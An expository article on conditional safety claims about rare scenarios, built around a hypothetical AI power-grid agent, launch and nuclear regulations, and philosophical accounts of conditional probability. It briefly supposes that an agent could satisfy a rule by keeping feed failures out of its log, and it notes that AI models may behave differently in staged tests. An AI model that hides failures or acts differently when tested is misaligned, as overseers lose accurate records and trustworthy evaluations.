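# Conditional safety claims about rare or never-observed deployment scenarios

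## What a conditional safety claim is

A conditional safety claim is a statement about how likely a system is to cause harm if a particular situation arises. An example is "If the control centre loses its data feed, the agent causes harm in at most 1 case in 100." Regulators have long set limits of this form for rockets and nuclear reactors, and the same form appears in arguments about AI systems that act with little supervision. If the situation comes up every day, anyone can check the claim by counting how often harm follows, but if it has come up only twice, or never, it is unclear what evidence could support the claim and sometimes even what the claim means.

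For example, an AI agent might schedule work on a power grid. In each run it uses live measurements from the control centre to decide which lines to take out of service and when to send the crews. The scenario, S, is the loss of the control centre's data feed during a storm. Engineers expect this about once in a million runs, so the scenario probability q, or P(S), is 10⁻⁶. A utility that starts a thousand runs a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for one such loss. The safe response is to stop and hand over to a human operator. Harm, H, means that the agent's schedule injures someone or cuts off customers, for instance because the agent kept using out-of-date readings. The conditional risk h is the probability of H if S occurs, and the claim is that h is at most 0.01.

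### Safety cases and risk estimates

Such claims usually form steps in a longer argument, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and carmakers and hospitals later adopted it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply it to the most capable AI systems. They divide a safety case into its objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Their sample objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷.

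That objective limits total risk. To defend it, a developer has to argue what the system would do in each situation it may meet. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers rely too much on tests finding nothing bad at release. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but they base their case on design decisions made throughout development. The complaint applies especially to rare scenarios. A million realistic trial runs of the grid agent would include S about once, so finding nothing bad in them would be very weak evidence about h.

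Risk analysts have a standard way of laying the situations out. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk is a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. If the scenarios do not overlap and together cover everything that can happen, the probability of harm is a sum over them:

P(H) = P(S₁) × P(H given S₁) + P(S₂) × P(H given S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(H given Sₙ)

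No analyst can list everything that can happen. The usual repair, which TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* teaches, is one further scenario for all "other" possibilities. With invented and rounded numbers, the split for one run of the grid agent might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of harm in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storm, feed working | 0.99 | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |
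| Storm, feed working | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Storm, feed lost (S) | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Anything else | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |

The total is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and S contributes only a thirtieth of it. If the agent instead caused harm every time the feed failed, h would be 1 and the total would rise to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. A utility that tolerates a total of 10⁻⁵ would accept both agents, even though the first almost always stops in the scenario and the second always causes harm.

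### The ratio formula

The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(H given S) = P(H and S) / P(S), provided that P(S) is greater than zero

In the table, the agent meets the scenario and does harm in 10⁻⁸ of runs, and dividing by 10⁻⁶ gives back 0.01. The formula also shows that a bound on total risk gives little information about h. Harm in the scenario is part of all harm, so h is at most P(H)/q. If the utility has established only that P(H) is below 10⁻⁵, the bound is h ≤ 10, which is true of any probability. To establish h ≤ 0.01 this way, the utility would have to show that total risk is below 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower than it needs for any other purpose.

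Safety engineers use the same ratio for machine learning. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) considers the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the operating environment and requires the system to keep its guarantees on at least a set share of them, with each input weighted by how often it arises in use. The result therefore depends on the operational profile, which is the frequencies of the different kinds of situation. Burton concedes that no one can characterise these frequencies perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

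The difficulty remains even in a narrow scenario. Suppose that 90% of storm losses blank the agent's screen, and that the agent then causes harm in 0.1% of cases. In the other 10%, the screen keeps showing the last readings, which look normal, and the agent causes harm in 8% of cases. Then h is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.08, or about 0.009, and the claim is true. If new equipment makes the two kinds of loss equally common, h rises to about 0.04 and the claim is false, even though the agent has not changed. So h depends on the mix of cases within S, though not on how often S occurs.

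### Chance and uncertainty about it

A figure such as 0.01 can be an objective chance, meaning the fraction of feed losses that would end in harm if such losses kept happening under the same conditions. It can also be how strongly an assessor expects harm from a feed loss, given what the assessor knows. No one can observe the objective chance directly, and an assessor can be more or less unsure of it.

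Suppose an engineer is certain that the chance of harm in a feed loss is 0.1. A colleague thinks it equally likely that the agent always stops, which makes the chance 0, and that it has a fault that makes the chance 0.2. Both put the probability of harm in the next feed loss at 0.1. For harm in both of the next two losses, the engineer's probability is 0.01 and the colleague's is 0.02, because harm in the first would show the colleague that the agent has the fault. One harmless loss would lower the colleague's probability of harm in the following one to about 0.09 and leave the engineer's at 0.1. They also differ over the claim that the chance is at most 0.1. The engineer is sure of it, while the colleague's doubt (the assessor's probability that a stated bound is false) is one half.

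### Why state the conditional part separately

Even if total risk is what finally matters, it can be useful to single out one factor in one term of the sum, partly because the other factor may be unknown. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, reports that the most reliable expendable launchers fail about 1% of the time. New ones from experienced makers fail in about 30% of their first launches, and new ones from inexperienced makers fail about twice as often. This failure probability is typically the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of public risk. An analyst who assumes the failure has happened and asks what follows avoids most of that uncertainty.

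The frequency may also be known and about to change. Wilde's airline figures separate the frequency of accidents from the harm per accident. Between 1984 and 2013, US airlines had about 2.9 accidents per ten million departures, and an average accident killed 0.9 people on the ground, which makes 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ expected ground deaths per departure. If the accident rate had doubled with the same kinds of accident, expected ground deaths per departure would have doubled, but the average per accident would have stayed at 0.9. If the utility moves its agent to a coast where storms cut the feed once in 10,000 runs, q rises a hundredfold. The utility can still use its estimate of h if the mix of losses on the coast is similar, but it would need a new estimate of total risk.

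Some harms are so large that no one wants to rely on them being unlikely. An older US rule for reusable launch vehicles barred flights over populated areas "when failure consequences may be too great to be tolerated", however small the odds of failure.

Some safeguards exist only for the scenario. The grid agent's handover to an operator does nothing in an ordinary run, so its whole value is its effect on h. The rocket equivalent is the flight safety system, which ends the flight of an errant vehicle, often by destroying it. Wilde explains why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned to conditional risk to determine when a rocket needs such a system and how reliable the system must be.

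### The launch rule

The resulting rule is Part 450 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, and the FAA has issued all launch and re-entry licences under it since March 2026. The current *Safety criteria* in the eCFR contain both kinds of limit. For a launch as a whole, the expected number of casualties among the general public may not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴. Operators must also protect people in areas they do not control against a "high consequence event". They can do this by using a flight abort system, by having a record of reliability that the FAA accepts, or by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure mode, in any significant period of flight, leads to more than 1 × 10⁻³ conditional expected casualties.

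The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a compliance guide, defines the conditional figure by the ratio formula, but with expected casualties in place of a probability. It divides the expected casualties from an event by the probability of the event. A hypothetical failure mode that has a probability of one in a million and would cause 0.05 casualties on average uses up a two-thousandth of the limit on total risk, but exceeds the conditional limit by a factor of fifty. The rule requires a flight safety system that meets the stricter of two standards for a failure mode above 10⁻² conditional casualties, and the less strict standard for one between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

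The FAA also guards against the mixing problem. When it combines several events into one, it averages their conditional figures, weighted by probability, so a long stretch of harmless flight could hide a few dangerous seconds. It therefore asks operators to calculate the figure separately for each failure mode and normally for each second of flight. It sets a confidence level separately from the threshold, asking for 75% confidence that the figure is below it.

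The probability in a conditional safety claim can depend heavily on how the scenario is described. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003, investigators estimated how likely it had been that debris would injure someone on the ground. They put the probability of at least one casualty near 0.2 for a break-up at the actual time and place, but between 0.89 and 0.98 if the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston. The condition "if the shuttle breaks up on re-entry" covers both cases, so a useful estimate also needs to specify where the break-up happens.

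### The nuclear goal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the idea to containment, the leak-tight structure around a reactor. The scenario is damage to the reactor core, and the harm is failure of the containment. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation for New Reactors* (2015) sets a goal of less than 0.1 for the conditional probability of containment failure given core damage, across all core-damage sequences in the risk model combined. It also sets goals for total frequency: core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. The conditional goal does not follow from these frequency goals. A design that only just met the core-damage and containment goals would lose its containment once in 100,000 years, which is ten times the frequency limit for a large release.

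The figure dates from 1990. *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences, and the Definition of Containment* (Taylor, 1992) quotes the staff's original wording, that the probability "should not exceed approximately 0.1". The Commission approved this as a basis for guidance but told the staff not to impose it as a requirement. Applicants may instead show by engineering analysis that the containment would hold for about 24 hours after core damage begins and remain a barrier afterwards.

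The Commission added that the goal should not discourage accident prevention, as it could in the following case. Suppose a design has a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, and the containment fails in 8% of core-damage accidents. Its engineers then eliminate half of these accidents, all mild enough that the containment would have held. The plant is safer, because core damage is half as frequent and accidents with containment failure are no more frequent than before. But the conditional probability of containment failure has doubled to 16%, so the design misses the goal. A low h is therefore useful only together with a limit on total risk, which both regulators set.

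### Four states of the record

The evidence for a conditional claim depends on what has happened so far, and "we have no data on that" can describe several different situations.

The scenario may have occurred a few times, as with airline accidents. From thirty years of records, Wilde reports a mean of 0.91 ground deaths per fatal accident, with a 95th-percentile upper bound of 3.85, so even an estimate based on real cases can be uncertain by a factor of four.

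The condition in a conditional safety claim may never have occurred. The NRC's *Content of Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Information in Light-Water Power Reactor* (2026) directs staff to check the conditional containment figure when a company that relies on a risk assessment applies for a construction permit, before the reactor has been built and so before any core damage could have occurred. The NRC stops using the figure once the plant has loaded its fuel. The FAA attaches no probability threshold to "reasonably foreseeable". A failure mode counts if a methodical assessment of the whole vehicle can identify it, even if no rocket has ever failed that way.

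The scenario may have occurred without anyone noticing. On 14 August 2003, the control room alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. The operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they suspected a fault, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body. Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees, and the resulting blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. If the lines had held, the alarm failure might never have been recorded. Such gaps in the record also affect tests of AI systems, and they can distort h in either direction. If people discover feed losses mainly because harm followed, the recorded share of harmful losses is too high. If the log holds only losses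 that the agent recognised and reported, the share is probably too low.

Finally, the scenario may have probability zero in the model being used. Reactor analysts "screen out" hazards that they judge negligible, and the NRC asks them to justify each omission. Its guidance also excludes malevolent acts from part of the analysis. An omitted hazard effectively has probability zero in the calculation. Similarly, the grid planners might assume that the control centre's main and backup links never fail together. S then has probability zero in their model and the ratio formula gives no value for h, even though a storm can still bring down both links.

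## Four meanings of "if the scenario occurs"

The ratio formula formalizes only one meaning of "If the feed fails, the agent is safe". Logicians and statisticians use at least three others, and the same agent can score 0.9999 under one meaning and zero under another. In the table, "safe" means the run ends without harm.

| Reading | What the sentence means for the grid agent | The probability in question |
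|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | In this run, either no storm cuts the feed or the agent is safe | P(not-S or safe) |
| Conditional probability | Of the runs in which a storm cuts the feed, most end safely | P(safe given S), or 1 − h |
| Counterfactual | In a particular run in which the feed held, the agent would have been safe if it had failed | The probability of safety had S occurred, given what did happen |
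| Intervention | If someone disconnects the feed during a storm, the agent is safe | P(safe given do(S)) |

The symbol do(S) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means causing S from outside. No one can cause a storm, so here do(S) means disconnecting the feed during a storm. Pearl ranks the last three readings in a hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing (conditional probability), doing (intervention) and imagining (counterfactual).

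### The vacuous-truth trap

A material conditional is false in only one case, when the scenario occurs and harm follows. Every run in which the feed holds makes it true, whatever the agent would have done without the feed. Its probability is therefore

P(not-S or safe) = 1 − q × h

On the stormy coast, q is 1 in 10,000. Even for an agent that causes harm in every feed failure (h = 1), the material conditional has a probability of 0.9999, the lowest possible for any agent there. The opposite claim, "If the feed fails, the agent causes harm", also has a probability of at least 0.9999 for every agent.

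The figure can also improve just because the scenario has become less likely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), travellers put the probability that a road will be impassable if it snows at 0.2. As the probability of snow falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the probability of the material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In the same way, a utility that moves its always-harmful agent inland, where q is 10⁻⁶, raises the figure from 0.9999 to 0.999999, although the agent is no safer in the scenario.

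Rules worded as material conditionals are also easy to evade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who tells a nurse to change a patient's dressing if the patient is alive in the morning. A nurse who smothers the patient overnight makes the material conditional true. Similarly, a grid agent could satisfy the rule "in every run, either the log shows no feed failure or the agent stops" by keeping failures out of the log.

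The material reading is still useful. If an engineer proves that S and harm cannot occur together, and S remains possible, the probability of the material conditional and the conditional probability of safety given S are both 1. When the material conditional is less than certain, the two probabilities can differ greatly. The probability of the material conditional is 1 − q × h. Because q × h is the scenario's term in the sum for total risk, it is the right quantity to use when setting a limit on that total.

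### The thesis of Adams and Stalnaker

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a more natural way to judge a conditional. Two people who argue about "If p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. For the grid agent, this means ignoring the runs in which the feed holds and comparing safe feed failures with harmful ones, which gives the probability that the agent is safe given that the feed fails. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) reports that psychologists have found people tend to judge conditionals this way.

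In the 1960s the philosopher Ernest Adams turned this into the thesis that people should accept "if A, then C" to the degree that C is probable given A. Robert Stalnaker went further and looked for a proposition, true or false like any other, whose probability would always equal the conditional probability. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, also separate the two theses by scope, since Adams's covers simple conditionals, while Stalnaker's also covers conditionals that contain other conditionals.

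Stalnaker's version would simplify a safety case by letting an assessor treat "if the feed fails, the agent is safe" as an ordinary proposition with a probability of, say, 0.99. The assessor could then join it to other claims with "and" and "or" and apply the usual rules of probability. But in 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proved that, in general, no proposition can have a probability that always equals the corresponding conditional probability.

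The result is a problem for the plain conditional "if the feed fails, the agent is safe", but not for a claim about an objective chance, such as "the chance of harm in a feed failure is at most 0.01". The claim about chance is an ordinary statement that is true or false even if the feed never fails, and an assessor can be 95% sure of it.

### Lewis's triviality result

Let "S → safe" be the proposition that Stalnaker wanted. Suppose its probability equals P(safe given S), both now and after the assessor learns something new. Suppose also that safe and harmful feed failures are both possible. The proof takes five steps.

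1. Every run is either safe or harmful, so by the law of total probability, P(S → safe) = P(S → safe given safe) × P(safe) + P(S → safe given harm) × P(harm).
2. If the assessor learns that the run was safe, the probability of S → safe becomes the probability of safety given both S and safety, which is 1.
3. If the assessor learns that the run was harmful, it becomes the probability of safety given both S and harm, which is 0.
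4. With these values, the equation in step 1 reduces to P(S → safe) = P(safe).
5. P(S → safe) also equals P(safe given S), by assumption. So P(safe given S) = P(safe), which means that losing the feed makes no difference to safety.

For the grid agent with an h of 0.01, P(safe given S) is 0.99, while P(safe) over all runs is about 0.9999997, so the assumption must be wrong. Lewis called this a triviality result because the assumption can hold only in cases too simple to be interesting.

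Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answered two objections. The first was that people learn more detailed evidence than just "the run was safe". He showed that a similar proof works for any finite list of detailed, mutually exclusive pieces of evidence. The second was that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence, so he gave another proof in which learning only makes the evidence more probable. He accepted that an assessor could avoid the proofs' conclusion by letting "→" stand for a different proposition whenever their probabilities change. The assessor would then be making a new claim after each new piece of evidence, even if the wording stayed the same.

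Alan Hájek found a simpler counting argument in 1989. Suppose a run has three equally likely outcomes: the feed holds, the feed fails safely, or the feed fails with harm. P(safe given S) is 1/2. But any proposition about the outcome is true in none, one, two or all three cases, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Conditionals without a truth value

Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1936 that a conditional has no truth value when its condition is false. "If the feed fails, the agent is safe" is then true after a safe feed failure, false after a harmful one, and void if the feed holds, like a bet that is called off. Cantwell (2006) defends the same truth conditions in *Indicative conditionals*. In the version by Égré and colleagues, the probability of a conditional is the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is true or false. This excludes runs in which the feed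 holds, so the result is 1 − h. Lewis's proof no longer works because step 1 uses the law of total probability, which does not hold in general for sentences that can be void.

Difficulties begin when an assessor combines claims, as in "if a storm cuts the feed, the agent is safe, and if not, the agent is safe". De Finetti counted an "and" sentence as true only if both parts are true. Here one part is void in every run, because a storm either cuts the feed or doesn't. The whole sentence can therefore be false but never true, and its probability is zero however good the agent is. Égré and colleagues avoid this by counting an "and" sentence as true when one part is true and the other is void.

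Schwarz points out in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that this repair brings back the trap, because joining a conditional to something certain turns it into a material conditional. Suppose the coastal utility's agent always causes harm when the feed fails. The claim "if the feed fails, the agent is safe" has a probability of zero on its own, but joining it by "and" to "the agent schedules line repairs", which everyone knows to be true, gives a conjunction with a probability of 0.9999. An assessor who uses this logic should therefore report the conditional claim separately.

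Sanfilippo and colleagues instead give the conditional a number in the void case. Its value is 1 after a safe feed failure, 0 after a harmful one and 1 − h when the feed holds, so its average value is also 1 − h. They avoid Lewis's conclusion by rejecting the principle that "if B, then if A, C" always means the same as "if A and B, then C". Steps 2 and 3 depend on that principle.

### Conditional event algebra

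A conditional event algebra is a set of rules for combining conditionals with "and", "or" and "not". Some follow de Finetti and leave a conditional undecided when its condition is false. Others make every conditional either true or false, but over a larger set of possibilities. *Boolean algebras of conditionals, probability and logic* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2020) replaces single outcomes with complete orderings of the outcomes. Hájek's three outcomes have six orderings. The first outcome in an ordering is what actually happens, and "if the feed fails, the agent is safe" is true if the safe failure comes before the harmful one. This holds in three of the six orderings, so the conditional has probability 1/2, which no proposition about the outcome alone could have.

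The orderings also show that Lewis's proof fails at step 2. If the assessor learns that the run was safe, four orders remain, and the safe failure comes before the harmful one in three of them. The probability of the conditional therefore rises to 3/4, but step 2 requires it to rise to 1. If the assessor learns only that the feed held, the probability stays at 1/2, so an uneventful run is no evidence about the scenario. When the outcomes are not equally likely, the orderings have unequal weights, but Flaminio and colleagues prove that the conditional's probability still equals the value given by the ratio formula. *Extension of Boolean algebra by a Bayesian operator* (2011) similarly avoids triviality by constructing the conditional outside the original set of events.

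The algebra of orderings can still give wrong answers about combined claims. Suppose only one of the utility's two control-room shifts has the correct handover manual, and no one knows which. "If the feed fails by day, the agent is safe" and "if the feed fails by night, the agent is safe" each have a probability of 1/2. They cannot both be right, so the probability of both should be zero, but the algebra multiplies the two probabilities and gives 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Richard Bradley, about two urns and one prize, to the approach that gives void conditionals a number. A safety case that needs both claims has to model what they have in common, which here is the single manual.

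### Conditioning and intervening

The conditional probability describes feed failures as they arise in use, which differ from those a tester causes by disconnecting the feed. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are more often tanned, because sunlight causes both, but giving people vitamin D would probably not tan them.

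On the coast, the severity of the storm plays the part of sunlight. Severe storms are far more likely to cut the feed, and they also bring down power lines, so the agent's last readings are dangerously wrong. Suppose the utility has these figures for 10,000 storms:

| | Severe storms | Moderate storms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of storms | 200 | 9,800 |
| Storms that cut the feed | 90 | 10 |
| Probability of harm once the feed has failed | 0.2 | 0.001 |

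Of the 100 natural feed failures, about 18 end in harm (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.001), so P(H given S) is 0.18. If testers disconnected the feed in all 10,000 storms, about 50 would end in harm (200 × 0.2 + 9,800 × 0.001), so P(H given do(S)) is 0.005. The agent passes a limit of 0.01 in the test and exceeds it eighteenfold in use. The two calculations use the same probabilities of harm but weight them differently:

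P(H given S) = sum over storm types of P(type given S) × P(H given S and type)

P(H given do(S)) = sum over storm types of P(type) × P(H given S and type)

The error can also go the other way. If the utility calls in extra staff before severe storms, the probability of harm might be 0.001 in severe storms and 0.02 in moderate ones. Then P(H given S) is about 0.003 and P(H given do(S)) is about 0.02, so the test would overstate the probability of harm in use.

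*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the extreme case. A hidden cause, present with probability p, completely determines two events that have no effect on each other. Observing the first event makes the second certain, but forcing the first to occur leaves the second at probability p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably independent causal process, so it need not be a human action. A rat that gnaws through the cable during a storm intervenes just as a tester does. If the rat caused the utility's only recorded feed failure, that failure is better evidence about do(S) than about h.

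The order of events matters too. A tester who sees fallen lines and then disconnects the feed learns how the agent copes with a grid that was already damaged. If the tester disconnects the feed first and then sees fallen lines, the agent's schedule may have contributed to the damage. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that Pearl's notation doesn't clearly distinguish these two cases, so a test report should record which event came first.

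### What would have happened

A counterfactual concerns one particular run. *Causal Inference* (2025) uses a bet on a coin flip to distinguish it from an intervention. Someone offers you $10,000 for a correct guess. You guess heads and lose. Guessing tails is no better than guessing heads as a policy, but given that the coin landed tails, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

Suppose a moderate storm passed last night and the feed held. To find what would have happened without the feed, Pearl's method starts from the evidence about that night, sets the feed to "failed" while cutting its links to its usual causes, and works out the consequences. The storm stays moderate, so the probability of harm is 0.001, compared with 0.2 after a severe storm and a test average of 0.005.

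Among the possible worlds where the feed fails, Stalnaker and Lewis instead consider the one most similar to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this can mislead. You draw one straw at random from 100, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If the straw is longer than 10 cm, the probability that it is shorter than 15 cm is only 10%. The nearest-world reading gives 91%, because for each 10 cm straw, the most similar case with a longer straw is the 11 cm one. For the grid agent, the feed failure most similar to an ordinary run is presumably a brief one with the lines still standing, so an assessor who imagines the scenario this way will tend to consider its mildest form.

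People also disagree about whether to hold the past fixed. An engineer might say that if the feed had failed last night, the storm would have been worse. Philosophers call this backtracking. Interventions rule it out, but nearest-world accounts can allow it, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains. According to *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws and changes the background conditions. If the engineer lets the storm's severity vary, the answer for last night rises from 0.001 to 0.18, the same as the conditional probability. An incident review therefore needs to state what it holds fixed.

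### What a regulator, a tester and an operator need

A regulator who sets a limit on h needs the conditional probability, calculated for the mix of feed failures that storms will actually cause. The FAA's casualty limit and the NRC's containment goal both have this form. The material conditional is relevant only to the separate limit on total risk.

A tester can measure P(H given do(S)) directly. To estimate h from it, the tester has to record the severity of each storm and weight the results by the share of feed failures that each kind of storm causes. In the example, the weights are 90% for 0.2 and 10% for 0.001, instead of 2% and 98%. If the feed has rarely or never failed, the weights have to come from engineering knowledge of the cables and the weather. The method also assumes that the agent treats a feed the tester has disconnected like one that a storm has cut. Whether AI models behave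 the same way in staged scenarios as in real ones is a separate empirical question.

An operator who suspects an intruder in the network and is considering disconnecting the feed needs to know what disconnecting it would do in the present weather. In a moderate storm the probability of harm is 0.001, so the regulator's figure of 0.18 would be a bad reason not to act. Easwaran notes that causal decision theorists make a similar correction by replacing the probability of a state given an act with something like the probability that the state would hold if the agent acted.

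If the feed fails by itself, the operator should condition on the failure and on everything else they observe. Before the operator checks the weather, the failure makes a severe storm 90% likely. Operators should also share their observations, because each may be conditioning on different ones. In an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two engineers at a nuclear plant each see only one of several warning lights. The lights show red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't, but their colours are random if the detector is broken. The first engineer sees red and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." The second sees green and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." Both have reasoned correctly, but a controller cannot assign a high conditional probability to both reports.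 Read as material conditionals, the two reports together imply that the detector is broken.

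## Conditional probability when the scenario has probability zero

The ratio formula gives no value for h if P(S) is zero, because it then divides zero by zero. It also gives none if P(S) has no value.

Both cases arise in safety work. The grid planners' model, in which the main and backup links never fail together, is an example of the first. So is any model with continuous quantities, because it gives probability zero to exact values. If the wind speed can be any number in a range, the probability that it is exactly 31 metres per second is zero, although the wind always has some exact speed. Sabotage can be an example of the second, because an analyst may have no probability for what an unknown attacker will decide.

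### Hájek's argument

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that a conditional probability is often clear even when the condition has no assigned probability, so the ratio formula cannot be what "conditional probability" means. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is obviously 1/2. But no one has said who Joe is, so there is no figure for the probability that he tosses it, which the formula needs as its denominator. In Hájek's example from physics, quantum mechanics gives a probability of 1/2 that a certain particle turns out to be "spin-up" if a physicist measures it, but no probability that the physicist will decide to measure it. Similarly, an engineer who has studied the grid agent's handover routine might judge that it would cope with a sabotaged feed 99 times in 100, without any view on how likely sabotage is.

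The missing probability can't be set at 1/2 just because Joe either tosses the coin or doesn't. The same reasoning would give 1/2 to his tossing it while whistling "Waltzing Matilda" and 1/2 to his tossing it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". He can't do both at once, so together these would make it certain that he tosses it.

A better reply is to consider every possible probability that Joe tosses the coin, since the ratio is 1/2 for all of them except zero. Hájek answers that this is no longer the ratio formula, and that people need conditional judgements to decide which probability functions to consider. Easwaran is more sympathetic to this reply, and treats most missing probabilities either as extremely imprecise or as a sign that the person has not considered the question. He thinks the best case against the ratio formula comes from models with infinitely many possibilities.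 At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. If there are as many outcomes as points on a line, nearly all of them must therefore have probability zero, and one of them will still occur.

Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint, so h must equal P(H and S)/P(S) whenever both probabilities have definite values and P(S) is above zero. In other cases, h is a basic judgement. He also reverses the usual order of definition by defining an ordinary probability as a probability conditional on something certain.

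### Two vehicles at the same speed

One of Hájek's examples is a point that falls at random on the Earth's surface. The point has probability zero of landing on the equator, because the equator has no area. Yet Hájek says that if it does land there, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Such answers are less certain than they look, as an example from traffic shows.

Two automated vehicles reach a merge. Their speeds, X and Y, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, in units of 100 km/h. If they arrive at the same speed, neither gives way, and the probability of harm is the square of that speed, which is 0.04 at 20 km/h and 0.81 at 90 km/h. The scenario S is that the vehicles have the same speed, which has probability zero. What is h, the probability of harm given S?

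An engineer could start with a small tolerance and then shrink it. Suppose "the same speed" means that the speeds differ by less than 1 km/h. On a square chart of all pairs of speeds, these pairs form a strip of constant width along the diagonal. Slow pairs and fast pairs are equally common in it, and as the strip narrows, the risk approaches

h = ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3

Now suppose "the same speed" means that the speeds are within 1% of each other. This allows a difference of 0.1 km/h at 10 km/h and 0.9 km/h at 90 km/h, so the region on the chart is a wedge that widens with speed. Fast pairs are now more common than slow ones, in proportion to their speed. The common speed has density 2x, and the risk approaches

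h = ∫₀¹ x² × 2x dx = 1/2

Yet the difference between two speeds is zero exactly when their ratio is one (leaving aside the case where both vehicles stand still), so the engineer has conditioned on the same event twice and found two different risks. A claim that h is at most 0.4 is true by one calculation and false by the other. A tolerance that grew with the square of the speed would give a third value, 3/5.

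This is the Borel–Kolmogorov problem. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, considers a random point on the Earth that lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, and asks how likely it is to be closer to the equator than to a pole. Half the circle's length is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71% of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point lies on some meridian, which suggests 0.71 for each meridian. Approximating the circle by a thin band of constant width leads to 1/2, while approximating it by a thin slice between neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator, leads to 0.71.

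### Kolmogorov's answer

Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the standard basis of probability theory, concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is "inadmissible". The event must belong to a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one occurs. For the vehicles, one partition sorts all pairs of speeds by their difference, and another sorts them by their ratio.

A conditional probability is then a function with a value for every member of the partition. For the partition by difference, Kolmogorov requires that for any event A and any range D of differences,

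P(A and the difference is in D) = ∫ P(A given difference d) × f(d) dd, taken over D

where f(d) is the density of the differences. This is the continuous version of the sum for total risk. Sorting by difference makes all common speeds equally likely at difference zero, so h is 1/3. Sorting by ratio gives the density 2x at ratio one, so h is 1/2. The results no longer contradict each other, because they are conditional on different partitions as well as on S.

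Even a fixed partition does not fully determine h. The equation constrains only integrals, and changing h at a single difference, such as zero, changes none of them. To get 1/3, the engineer must also assume that the distribution of speeds varies continuously with the difference. Easwaran sees no reason to expect every realistic model to have a continuous density that would settle the value. Continuity can also be a risky assumption about harm, because a vehicle's software may work perfectly at every nonzero difference yet have a fault that appears in an exact tie.

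Kolmogorov's answer implies that "the vehicles have the same speed" is an incomplete scenario description. The description must also specify the alternatives, which in practice means stating how anyone would tell that the scenario had occurred. A roadside monitor with a fixed error of 1 km/h corresponds to the strip, and one with an error of 1% corresponds to the wedge. With a stated tolerance, the scenario has a positive probability, about 0.02 for the strip and 0.01 for the wedge, so the ordinary ratio formula works again.

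Easwaran argues that every real use of conditional probability comes with a partition, usually supplied by the experiment, and that ignoring it causes errors even when no event has probability zero. In one puzzle, two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 reasons that two prisoners remain, one of whom will survive, so his own chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But "prisoner 1 dies" and "prisoner 2 dies" can both be true, so they do not form a partition. The relevant alternatives are the guard's two possible answers. If the guard is equally likely to give either answer when prisoner 3 is the survivor, prisoner 3's chance stays at 1/3. The same error can arise when a fault log records only one of several simultaneous faults, because a fault being recorded is a different event from the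 fault occurring.

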